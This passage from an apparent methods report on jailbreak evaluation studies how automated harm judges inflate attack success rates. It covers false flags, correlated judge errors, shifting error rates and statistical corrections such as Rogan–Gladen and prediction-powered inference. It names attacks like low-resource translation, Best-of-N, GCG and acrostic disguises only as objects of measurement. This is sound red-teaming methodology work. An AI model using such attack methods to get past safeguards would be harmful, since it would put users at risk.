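Nguyen and colleagues' data contain a clear case of this problem. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data and produced four responses to each. A scoring model picked one of the four, and a classifier then decided whether it was a success. For the model Vicuna, the classifier counted 40 of the 50 selected responses as successes. When the researchers read all 50, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so at least 21 of the 40 successes were translations. Across three models, this attack had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under refusal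 matching (96%) and the lowest under the language-model judge (2.7%).

Using one model to select responses and another to judge them helps only if the two make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate was only modestly lower when a separate scorer selected the responses than when the judge selected them itself. The scorer and the judge had the same kind of training, so they probably shared many errors.

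### Human labels for 6,642 flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most detailed check of judges under these conditions. It tested four open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests chosen at random from HarmBench. It used five attacks, counting plain repeated requests as one, and another of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

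Labelling everything would have cost too much, so the researchers first ran the StrongREJECT judge and kept only the responses it flagged. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated compliance with the request, so incorrect instructions could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

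By these labels, 1,437 responses were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The paper gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%, so the percentages are swapped. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5, which fits a harmful share of 22%. StrongREJECT was right about roughly one in five of the flags that people checked. Its PPV across all its flags could differ, because the researchers made sure that every combination of attack and model had at least 105 labelled responses.

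They then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a subset of 2,746 responses. Half the responses for each combination of attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% on those of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the cutoff didn't help much. For one judge, JailJudge, the area under the ROC curve on Llama-3.1-8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

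The "coin flip" of the title applies to responses that another judge had already flagged. These are much harder to judge than ordinary responses because the selection removes nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge would get right. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 safe responses, and 50 of these are flagged by both. The second judge is 99% specific overall, but it is wrong about half of the safe responses that the first one flagged. If it also catches 60% of the harmful responses that the first one flagged, its accuracy on a balanced set of flagged responses would be 55%, close to what the study found. The study's result is therefore consistent with the high specificities that Wan and colleagues measured on unselected responses.

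The researchers also corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's PPV. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. This correction suits an evaluation that stops at the first flag, because each success then depends on a single verdict. It lowers the rate too much when a prompt has several flagged responses, and it doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed. A later section covers more general corrections.

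The study gives stronger evidence that false positives build up through the number of attempts than that searches learn to fool the judge. Neither the human ratings nor the judges' scores rose consistently as the attacks progressed.

### Judges that share their errors

Using several judges is less effective at removing false flags if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested for this by measuring each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges made independent mistakes, accuracy would have stayed about the same. Instead, it fell from 51–59% on the full balanced set to 17–30%. When exactly one other judge was right, accuracy was 34–45%. At most one of the four judges was right on 971 responses, about 35% of the balanced set. With independent errors and the same overall accuracies, the share would be roughly a quarter.

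For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings either.

The same pattern appears outside jailbreak testing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better. The errors of their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong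 together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

Correlation between judges' errors matters for any rule that requires two judges to agree. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of safe responses, so the second judge removes 99% of the first judge's false flags. With a correlation of 0.21, both will flag about 0.2%, and the second judge removes about four-fifths of the false flags. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for the three leading models, it removes less than half. Their judges compared pairs of responses, so the correlations for harm judges may differ.

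### When repeated sampling holds up better

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that evaluators should sample many responses per prompt, and they checked whether the higher success rates from repeated sampling came from false flags. They used 100 HarmBench prompts, five attacks and four small open models, two of them specially hardened, with StrongREJECT as the judge.

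Two people labelled 400 responses that the judge had flagged. Of those from single attempts, 59% were harmful. The rest came from prompts where the judge had flagged exactly one of many responses. The researchers considered these flags the most likely to be mistakes, and 54% of these responses were harmful. If the 400 were split about evenly between the two groups, the five-point gap could easily be chance.

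Beyer and colleagues then corrected the success rates. For single attempts, they multiplied the rate by the PPV. For repeated attempts, they estimated the probability that at least one of a prompt's flags was correct. The table shows the results for GCG, one of the five attacks.

| Model | One attempt, raw | Corrected | 50 attempts, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 20% | 73% | 70% |
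| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 25% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 3% | 2% | 12% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, hardened | 6% | 5% | 37% | 35% |

The correction lowered most single-attempt rates by about a fifth but most 50-attempt rates by only about a twentieth. The researchers say the 50-attempt rates fell less because most successful prompts had several flagged responses, so at least one was probably harmful.

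The corrected figures are rough. A PPV of 59% should have cut the single-attempt rates by two-fifths, but the published reduction is half that. For another attack, one corrected rate is higher than the raw rate (4% against 3%), which should be impossible because the correction can only remove successes. Applying the full correction would widen the gap between single and repeated attempts. But the estimate for repeated attempts would also be too high if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same prompt.

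### Why several flags are better evidence than one

The two studies differ in how many flags support each success. If the PPV is 54% and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flag is correct is 54% for a prompt with one flag, 79% with two and 90% with three. In the GCG test on Llama 3.1 8B, the judge flagged about a third of single responses, so 50 attempts would produce about 16 flags per prompt on average. A Best-of-N success can instead mean one flag in thousands of attempts, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a single flag from that method gave very little confidence that the model had complied. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt rather than stopping at the first.

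The studies also report different figures for the same judge, 22% and 54% to 59%. Different attacks and labelling instructions probably explain part of this.

How strongly a flag indicates that a prompt is vulnerable also depends on how many times the prompt was tried. In the example above, 100 of the 1,000 prompts were vulnerable. The next table gives the probability that a prompt is vulnerable, given how many of its responses the judge flagged.

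| Flags on the prompt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 82% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After 1,000 attempts per prompt, the judge has wrongly flagged an average of one response on each safe prompt, while a vulnerable prompt should have about ten flags. A single flag is therefore strong evidence that the prompt is safe. Reporting only whether a prompt had any flags discards this information, so evaluators should publish the number of flags and attempts for each prompt.

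Counting flags works only if the judge's mistakes are scattered across prompts. If it wrongly flags 10% of the safe responses to one prompt, 100 attempts will produce about ten flags, and that prompt would look almost certainly vulnerable in the table. Someone has to read a few of the flagged responses to find out whether this has happened, and a later section explains how to choose them.

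## Whether a judge's error rates stay the same when harm becomes rarer

Most of the projections so far lower the true harm rate *θ* but keep the judge's sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f* at the values measured on a validation set. That would be right if harm became rarer only because there were more safe responses of the same kind. Usually, though, harm becomes rarer because a developer has trained the model to refuse more or an evaluator has switched to easier prompts. Both change what the safe responses look like and which harmful ones remain.

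### The false positive rate is an average

Safe responses come in several kinds. Some are plain refusals, some are partial answers that stop short of anything useful, and some are borderline material that a slightly stricter annotator would call harmful. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the shares of safe responses of each kind, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the shares of each kind that the judge wrongly flags, then

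*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃

Even if the judge treats each kind as before, *f* changes when their shares change. The table shows two illustrative judges. Judge A makes mistakes on borderline content, and Judge B reacts to alarming words, which refusals often repeat from the request.

| Kind of safe response | Share, older model | Share, newer model | Judge A flags | Judge B flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
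| Plain refusal | 60% | 95% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Partial answer | 30% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Borderline material | 10% | 1% | 30% | 5% |
| Overall *f*, older model | | | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Overall *f*, newer model | | | 0.6% | 6.8% |

Suppose the true harm rate falls from 5% to 0.5% between the two models, and both judges catch 90% of harmful responses. Judge A's measured rate falls from 8.8% to 1.0%, close to the true tenfold drop. Judge B's falls only from 9.5% to 7.2%.

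In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation behaved like Judge B. Of the 34 Llama-3 responses that it wrongly flagged, 32 were refusals. About 94% of both Llama-3's and Llama-2's responses contained a refusal phrase, so the share of refusals was nearly the same for both models. Yet calculating from the published refusal-matching rates, OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged about 6.6% of Llama-3's refusals and at most 2.3% of Llama-2's. The wording of the refusals probably explains the difference. If a model refused every request in Llama-3's style, its true harm rate would be zero, but its measured rate would be about 6.6%.

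Besides the weights, a judge's error rate on a single kind of response can also differ between models. *SARSteer* attributes its judge's false flags to surface cues about the topic, which remain in a refusal that goes on to discuss it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge with that weakness might reliably clear refusals but also clear harmful answers that begin with an apology.

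### A false positive rate that its own benchmark rules out

The clearest evidence that a judge's false positive rate can fail to transfer comes from a jailbreak benchmark published by MLCommons, which also runs AILuminate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open-weight models on 264 prompts covering 11 hazards, first as plain requests and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The judge is a pipeline of language models that checks for a refusal, decodes any cipher or unusual format, and then gives separate scores from 0 to 2 for whether the response treats the dangerous behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation.

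The researchers measured the judge's errors on 859 human-labelled responses, generated from 15 prompts, 10 jailbreaks and 12 models. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. This was the best balance among the candidates, and the researchers had favoured judges that miss few harmful responses.

That false positive rate should put a floor of 37.9% under the measured harm rate, but the benchmark's rates are far lower:

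| Responses | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes, plain requests | 1.56% |
| All hazards, plain requests | 11.08% |
| All hazards, under attack | 18.65% |

The violent crimes figure comes from 192 responses (24 prompts for each of eight models), of which the judge flagged three. With *f* at 37.9%, it would have flagged about 73 even if every response had been safe. Sampling error in the 37.9% is too small to explain the difference. If only 100 of the 859 labelled responses had been safe, the bottom of the 95% interval would still be about 29%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, the standard correction for judge error, gives a negative harm rate on these figures.

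The judge's false positive rate on the benchmark's own responses, averaged over hazards, must therefore have been at most 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues say that attacked responses are harder to judge and that the judge's error may vary by attack, hazard, model and condition, but they don't explain how the 37.9% fits with their results.

The most likely explanation is the mix of responses. The pipeline checks for refusals first and automatically counts clear ones as safe. Suppose it never flags a clear refusal and wrongly flags 37.9% of all other safe responses. The share of safe responses that were refusals must then be at least 1 − *m* / 0.379, which is 96% for plain requests about violent crimes, 71% for plain requests overall and 51% under attack. These are minimums because they assume that every flag was false. If half of the flags under attack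 were correct, the share would have to be about 72%.

Those shares are believable for plain requests, which current models often refuse. The explanation is incomplete for jailbreaks, because the 859 labelled responses also came from jailbreaks and should have included refusals too. They cover fewer than half of the 1,800 possible combinations of prompt, jailbreak and model, so the labelled set may have left out many easy refusals. The 12 models that wrote the labelled responses may also have refused less often than the eight in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues found that the human labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it, and they plan to label responses from more models next time.

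The 37.9% figure may also be mislabelled. If it were the share of *flags* that were false, it would fit every measured rate, and the true harm rate under attack would be about 14%. But the paper twice defines it as the share of safe responses that were flagged, so this explanation would require a mistake in the text.

The mismatch is harder to explain because the researchers chose their judge by its performance on the same labelled responses they used to measure its error rates. This tends to make the published rates lower than they would be on new responses of the same kind.

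### When the judge's errors change between the two conditions

The benchmark's main result is the Resilience Gap, the rise in the measured harm rate when the prompts are turned into jailbreaks. It averages 7.57 percentage points. Using the same judge in both conditions removes its false positives from the gap only if its false-positive rate, *f*, is the same in both, and the researchers say responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge.

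Suppose a model's true harm rate is 5% on both plain requests and jailbreaks. If the judge catches 83.6% of harmful responses, as it did on the labelled set, and wrongly flags 3% of safe responses to plain requests and 12% of safe responses to jailbreaks, the measured harm rates are 7.0% and 15.6%. The 8.6-point gap is larger than the published average, even though the jailbreaks did not change the true harm rate.

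The results by hazard are compatible with some distortion of this kind. On plain requests, the measured rates ran from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, all 11 hazards fell between 14.78% and 22.66%, with the largest rises where the plain rates had been lowest. Maple and colleagues' explanation is that a jailbreak disguises the request, so rates can rise most for the hazards that models refuse most reliably. The same pattern would appear if the judge wrongly flagged more safe responses under attack, since that would raise low rates more than high ones. False flags can't explain all of the change, because the rate for sexual content fell to 17.67%, and jailbreaks do extract harmful answers from models. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the 7.57-point difference is real.

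Three of the eight models had a negative gap, so they looked safer under attack. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them. Maple and colleagues also consider whether the judge failed to decode an obfuscated answer, which would have lowered its sensitivity.

### Sensitivity moves as well

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers direct evidence on sensitivity from a Chinese benchmark. The researchers wrote 538 risky queries and used 21 kinds of disguise to turn them into 8,877 more. Four models answered all of them. Depending on the model, 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to the original queries were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of responses to the disguised ones.

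They then tested seven judges on the responses to the disguised queries. No judge had both the highest sensitivity and the lowest false positive rate. Two of the disguises used acrostics, in which certain characters in the text spell out the message, and both lowered the sensitivity of all seven judges. The average sensitivity over these responses therefore depends on how many acrostics the set contains, and it probably underestimates sensitivity on plain queries.

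The researchers calculated the false positive rate only from safe responses to risky queries, so it may not apply to a chatbot's ordinary traffic either. Their reference labels came from several language models, and three experts audited samples. If a judge makes the same mistakes as those models, its measured error rates will be too low.

A drop in sensitivity matters most for the upper limit on the true harm rate, *m* / *s*. An evaluator who measures *s* on blatant cases and then tests a model whose remaining failures are subtle will set that limit too low.

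### What medicine calls the spectrum effect

Medical tests have the same problem, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein were the first to report, in 1978, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. They observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, for example with the severity or location of the disease. A study that recruits too narrow a range of patients can therefore give a misleading estimate of how the test will perform in practice.

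*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's error rates can change with the population. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar for diabetes. Every measurement contains some error, and even a small error can put people close to the cut-off on the wrong side, so the share of people misclassified depends on how many are near it. A pregnancy test would look excellent in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or not pregnant, but less accurate in a wider population that includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

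In their hypothetical example, a doctor is considering a new test for a bacterial infection that about 10% of his patients with cold symptoms have. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Those figures give a PPV of 78%, meaning that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. Another study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a PPV of 50%. Both calculations use the correct base rate, but the PPVs differ because the error rates come from different groups of people. A judge's validation set that consists of blatant harm and plain refusals resembles the first study.

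In a review of 23 meta-analyses that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in about one in three. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. If judges followed the lower figure, moving from a validation set that is 20% harmful to a test set that is 1% harmful would raise specificity by about two points, which is as large as Llama Guard 3's entire false positive rate in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Medical averages can't be applied to judges that literally, but the direction is good for evaluators, since specificity tends to be higher when harm is rarer.

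### How much this could soften the base-rate problem

Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated a disease that becomes rarer because the whole population gets healthier, while the cut-off stays the same. The table below applies that idea to a judge. It assumes that the severity of responses follows a bell curve and that responses above a fixed cut-off are harmful. The judge's estimate of severity has a random error with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the curve. A safer model has the same curve, shifted towards lower severity. At a harm rate of 20%, this judge has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 95%, almost the same as in their simulation. The last two columns show what we would predict if we assumed that those error rates stayed fixed.

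| True harm rate | *s* | *f* | PPV | Measured rate | PPV, fixed errors | Measured rate, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 4.8% | 82% | 21% | 82% | 21% |
| 5% | 82% | 1.8% | 71% | 5.8% | 49% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 79% | 0.5% | 61% | 1.3% | 15% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 76% | 0.08% | 49% | 0.15% | 2% | 4.9% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate would be about 49 times the true rate if the judge's error rates stayed fixed, but only about 1.5 times the true rate if they changed as harm became rarer. As the model gets safer, fewer of its safe responses are near the cut-off, so the judge wrongly flags fewer of them. Half of the flags are still false in this second case, but the measured rate falls as the true rate falls.

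This case is optimistic because it assumes that all of the judge's mistakes are near misses. Real judges also make blunders unrelated to severity, such as flagging a refusal because it contains the word "bomb". Suppose the same judge also wrongly flags one safe response in 200 for such reasons. At a true rate of 0.1%, its PPV falls from 49% to about 12%, and its measured rate rises from 0.15% to 0.65%. Blunders don't become rarer as the model gets safer, so they eventually make up nearly all of the false flags.

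How a judge's error rates change as harm becomes rarer therefore depends on why it makes mistakes. For Pinterest's labeller, whose false flags mostly fall just short of breaking a policy, *f* should fall. For OpenAI Moderation, it may not fall at all. The earlier projections for Llama Guard 3, which kept *f* at 2%, are probably too pessimistic if its false flags were mostly borderline content and about right if they were mostly blunders. An evaluator can read the false flags to find out which they were.

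### Human labels shift too

All of these error rates are measured against human labels, and people also label differently when what they are looking for is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In radiology and airport baggage screening, people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how error rates change with the base rate when people sort pictures of white blood cells into cancerous ("blast") and healthy cells. They first reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students labelled blocks of pictures after being told what share were blasts. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. As the share rose, the miss rate fell and the false-alarm rate rose.

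The usual remedy is to have several people label each picture, but in the 10% condition the miss rate rose as the researchers increased the group from one labeller to seven. A majority vote helps only if each voter is right more than half the time, and these labellers all leaned towards "healthy", so their mistakes were not independent and did not cancel out.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and labellers got feedback on these and were ranked by how they labelled them. The researchers wanted labels for the other two-thirds, 20% of which were blasts in every condition. The share of blasts among the feedback images was 20% for some groups and 50% for others. Half of the groups answered yes or no, and half gave a probability.

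When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individual labellers missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly labelled about 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When blasts made up 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the share of blasts in the pictures to be labelled had not changed. Both error rates therefore depend on how common positives seem to the labeller, which the people running the project can change without changing the data to be labelled. Asking labellers for probabilities reduced the misses once the researchers pooled the answers. When they also rescaled each person's probabilities, and then the pooled ones, against the pictures with known answers, the group missed about 9% of the blasts and wrongly labelled about 3% of the healthy cells.

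The bias can also carry over to classifiers like those used as safety judges. Neural networks trained on the pooled yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels themselves.

The same response can get a different reference label depending on which other responses are in the set. A labeller will tend to call doubtful cases harmful when half the validation set is harmful, and safe when the set is a random sample from a well-defended model. The judge's measured *s* and *f* would then differ between the two sets even if its verdict on any given response stayed the same.

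Labelling errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, scores 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that a labeller misses 35% of the harmful responses and labels 0.5% of the safe ones harmful, and that the labeller's mistakes are independent of the judge's.

| | Against error-free labels | Against this labeller |
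|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 52% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Judge's PPV | 48% | 31% |

The labeller gets the overall harm rate almost right because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, but a good judge appears to miss half of the harm. Most of the drop in measured sensitivity comes from the roughly 50 safe responses that the labeller wrongly called harmful, compared with 65 harmful ones labelled correctly. The judge correctly leaves nearly all of those 50 unflagged, and they are counted as misses. But if people and judges tend to overlook the same subtle harm, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

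The percentages for blood cells shouldn't be applied directly to chatbot responses. The students and platform users were looking at pictures of a kind few of them knew well, while annotators of harmful text read at their own pace, usually with a written guideline. Some of these annotators agree closely. Nine people who labelled the same 40 responses for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark had an inter-rater reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, though only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scores behind it. But a single reviewer labelled the rest of the 859 responses, and agreement wouldn't reveal a shared lean towards "safe", since the labellers who missed the blasts also agreed with one another.

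## Correcting a measured harm rate for judge error

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate can work backwards from the measured harm rate to the true one. The measured rate is *m* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*θ*. Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *s* − *f* gives

*θ* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wanted to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive, and showed that this share is a bad estimate by itself. Subtracting *f* removes the positive rate that false positives would produce even if no one had the disease, and dividing by *s* − *f* rescales the remainder to estimate the true rate.

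The formula needs values of *s* and *f* that hold for the test responses, which the previous section showed is often doubtful. They also have to come from the same judge with the same cutoff, so anyone who changes the cutoff has to measure them again. When Wan and colleagues counted only a GPT-4o judge's maximum score as harmful, instead of 3 or more on its scale of 1 to 5, the measured rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3%.

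### A worked example

Suppose a judge flags 220 of 10,000 responses, so *m* = 2.2%. On a validation set it wrongly flagged 20 of 1,000 safe responses, so *f* = 2%, and it caught 94 of 100 harmful ones, so *s* = 0.94. The corrected rate is

(0.022 − 0.020) / (0.94 − 0.02) = 0.0022, or 0.22%

If the estimates of *s* and *f* are right, the raw figure was ten times too high. But the corrected rate is very sensitive to the estimate of *f*. If the judge had wrongly flagged 21 safe responses instead of 20, the corrected rate would be 0.11%. With 22 it would be zero, and with 23 it would be negative. If *s* were 0.84 instead of 0.94, the corrected rate would move only from 0.22% to 0.24%.

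The variance of the estimate shows the same thing. Let *n* be the number of test responses, and *n*(safe) and *n*(harmful) the numbers of labelled responses behind *f* and *s*. The variance is

[ *m*(1 − *m*) / *n* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*) / *n*(safe) + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*) / *n*(harmful) ] / (*s* − *f*)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the test responses, the false positive rate and the sensitivity. In the example, the false positive rate accounts for 90% of the variance, the test responses for 10% and the sensitivity for about 0.01%. The standard error is 0.51 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.8% to 1.2%.

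More test prompts shrink only the first term, and more labelled safe responses shrink the second. Reducing the standard error of *f* to 0.05 percentage points would take 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0005², or about 78,000, labelled safe responses. The table shows the interval for several combinations.

| Labelled safe responses | Interval, 10,000 test responses | Interval, 100,000 test responses |
|---|---|---|
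| 1,000 | −0.8% to 1.2% | −0.7% to 1.2% |
| 10,000 | −0.2% to 0.6% | −0.1% to 0.5% |
| 78,000 | −0.1% to 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.4% |

Only the last combination can rule out a harmless model. If people instead labelled 78,000 randomly chosen responses from the model and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 0.18% to 0.25%.

### Negative rates and small validation sets

A harm rate can't be negative, so a negative estimate means either that chance moved *m* or *f* a little or that the assumed error rates don't fit the test data. An interval that dips slightly below zero suggests chance. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark from the previous section, the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

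Medical studies often have the same difficulty with small validation sets. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), Edwards, Zivich and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test among pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of 225 tested positive, or 5.3%. The validation study included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive, so *f* was 3.1%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If that one woman had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

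Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed a better-known case, an antibody survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County in California, and 50 were positive (1.5%). After adjusting for the make-up of their sample, they reported a prevalence between 2.5% and 4.2%, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had recorded. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 uninfected people, a false positive rate of 0.5%, but the data are also compatible with a rate of 1.5%, which would be enough to explain all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter's 95% interval for the prevalence was 0% to 1.8%.

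Their method is Bayesian. It starts with a range of possible values for *θ*, *s* and *f*, all between 0 and 1, and keeps the combinations that could plausibly have produced the counts. The estimate of *θ* therefore can't be negative, and it reflects the uncertainty in *f* without a separate formula. The method also allows error rates to vary between validation studies, which is useful for judges because the same judge may have been tested on several models. There were 13 studies of specificity but only three of sensitivity. With few assumptions about how much the studies differed, the upper end of the interval for *θ* rose to 16%, because the data could not rule out a very insensitive test. Assuming more strongly that the studies were similar brought the interval back to 0.1% to 2.1%. The analyst chooses between these assumptions, so a reader needs to know which one produced the published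 interval.

### When the judge made no false flags

If a judge wrongly flags none of the labelled safe responses, the estimate of *f* is zero and the variance formula assigns it no uncertainty. That is wrong, because a small sample could easily miss a rare error. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 / *n* for the 95% interval of an event's rate when the event doesn't happen in *n* trials. The limit comes from solving (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

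A judge with no false flags in 1,000 safe responses could therefore have a false positive rate of up to 0.3%. At a true harm rate of 0.1%, that rate would make three-quarters of its flags false. To show that *f* is below 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 30,000 labelled safe responses with no false flags.

Unless the judge is worse than chance, *f* can be no higher than the measured rate, and finding this limit requires no labels. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this limit to mass testing in Slovakia. It treated every positive result as false, computed the positive rate in each of 79 counties, and took the lowest upper confidence limit as a cap on the test's false positive rate. An evaluator could do the same with the hazard categories in a test set if the judge's false positive rate is equal across them.

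### Intervals and how to divide the labels

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator for language-model judges and give a confidence interval that works better in small samples. They count a correct answer as "positive", so their sensitivity corresponds to a harm judge's specificity and their specificity to its sensitivity. Before computing the interval, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of labelled examples, and about two of each to the test set. They then shift the centre slightly and cut off anything outside 0% to 100%. In the worked example, this gives an interval of 0% to 1.1%.

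The added failure also solves the problem of a judge with no observed errors, whose estimated error rate can no longer be exactly zero.

Their simulations used 1,000 test answers, 200 labelled answers, and a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did. The simulated accuracies were spaced five percentage points apart, so if we treat wrong answers as harmful ones, the lowest nonzero harm rate tested was 5%.

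Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between the two classes. In the notation used here, with harmful as positive, the rule for the shortest interval is

*n*(safe) / *n*(harmful) ≈ (1/*m* − 1) × √(*f* / (1 − *s*))

The first factor is large when the judge flags few responses, because an error in *f* then affects nearly every response, while an error in *s* affects very few. In the worked example, the rule gives about 26 safe labels for each harmful one. The paper's procedure starts with a pilot of about ten labels per class to estimate the two error rates, then uses the rule to allocate the remaining labels.

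The rule uses *m* in place of *θ*, which is fine when the judge is nearly perfect but not when most flags are false. Using the corrected rate of 0.22% instead of *m* gives a best ratio of about 270 to 1. But with 1,000 labels in total, a ratio of 26 to 1 gives an interval of ±1.0 points, about the same as the best ratio, while an even split gives ±1.4 points.

A typical validation set, half harmful and half safe, therefore wastes most of its harmful labels if it is only used to correct a low harm rate. The harmful labels still help show which harms the judge misses.

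### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the measured rate without estimating *s* or *f*. People and the judge both label the same random sample of the model's own responses. The evaluator subtracts the human harm rate in the sample from the judge's flag rate to get the judge's average excess, then subtracts that from the measured rate on the full test set. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 22 flags and two harmful responses, an excess of about two percentage points. Subtracting this from the measured 2.2% leaves 0.2%.

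A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = *h* + *λ* × (*m* − *m*(sample))

Here *h* is the human harm rate in the sample, and *m*(sample) is the judge's flag rate there. If the judge flags a larger share of the full test set than of the sample, the sample probably has a lower harm rate than the full set, so the estimate rises by an amount that depends on the weight *λ*. Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, setting it to 0 ignores the judge, and PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance of the estimate.

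*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third version based on the efficient influence function, a tool for finding the estimator with the smallest possible variance. The method replaces each verdict with the probability that a human would call the response harmful, given that verdict. In the worked example, this is about 9% for a flagged response and 0.01% for an unflagged one. The method averages these probabilities over all responses, then adds their average error on the labelled sample. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, this method, PPI++ and maximum likelihood all have the same variance in large samples. Ordinary PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest.

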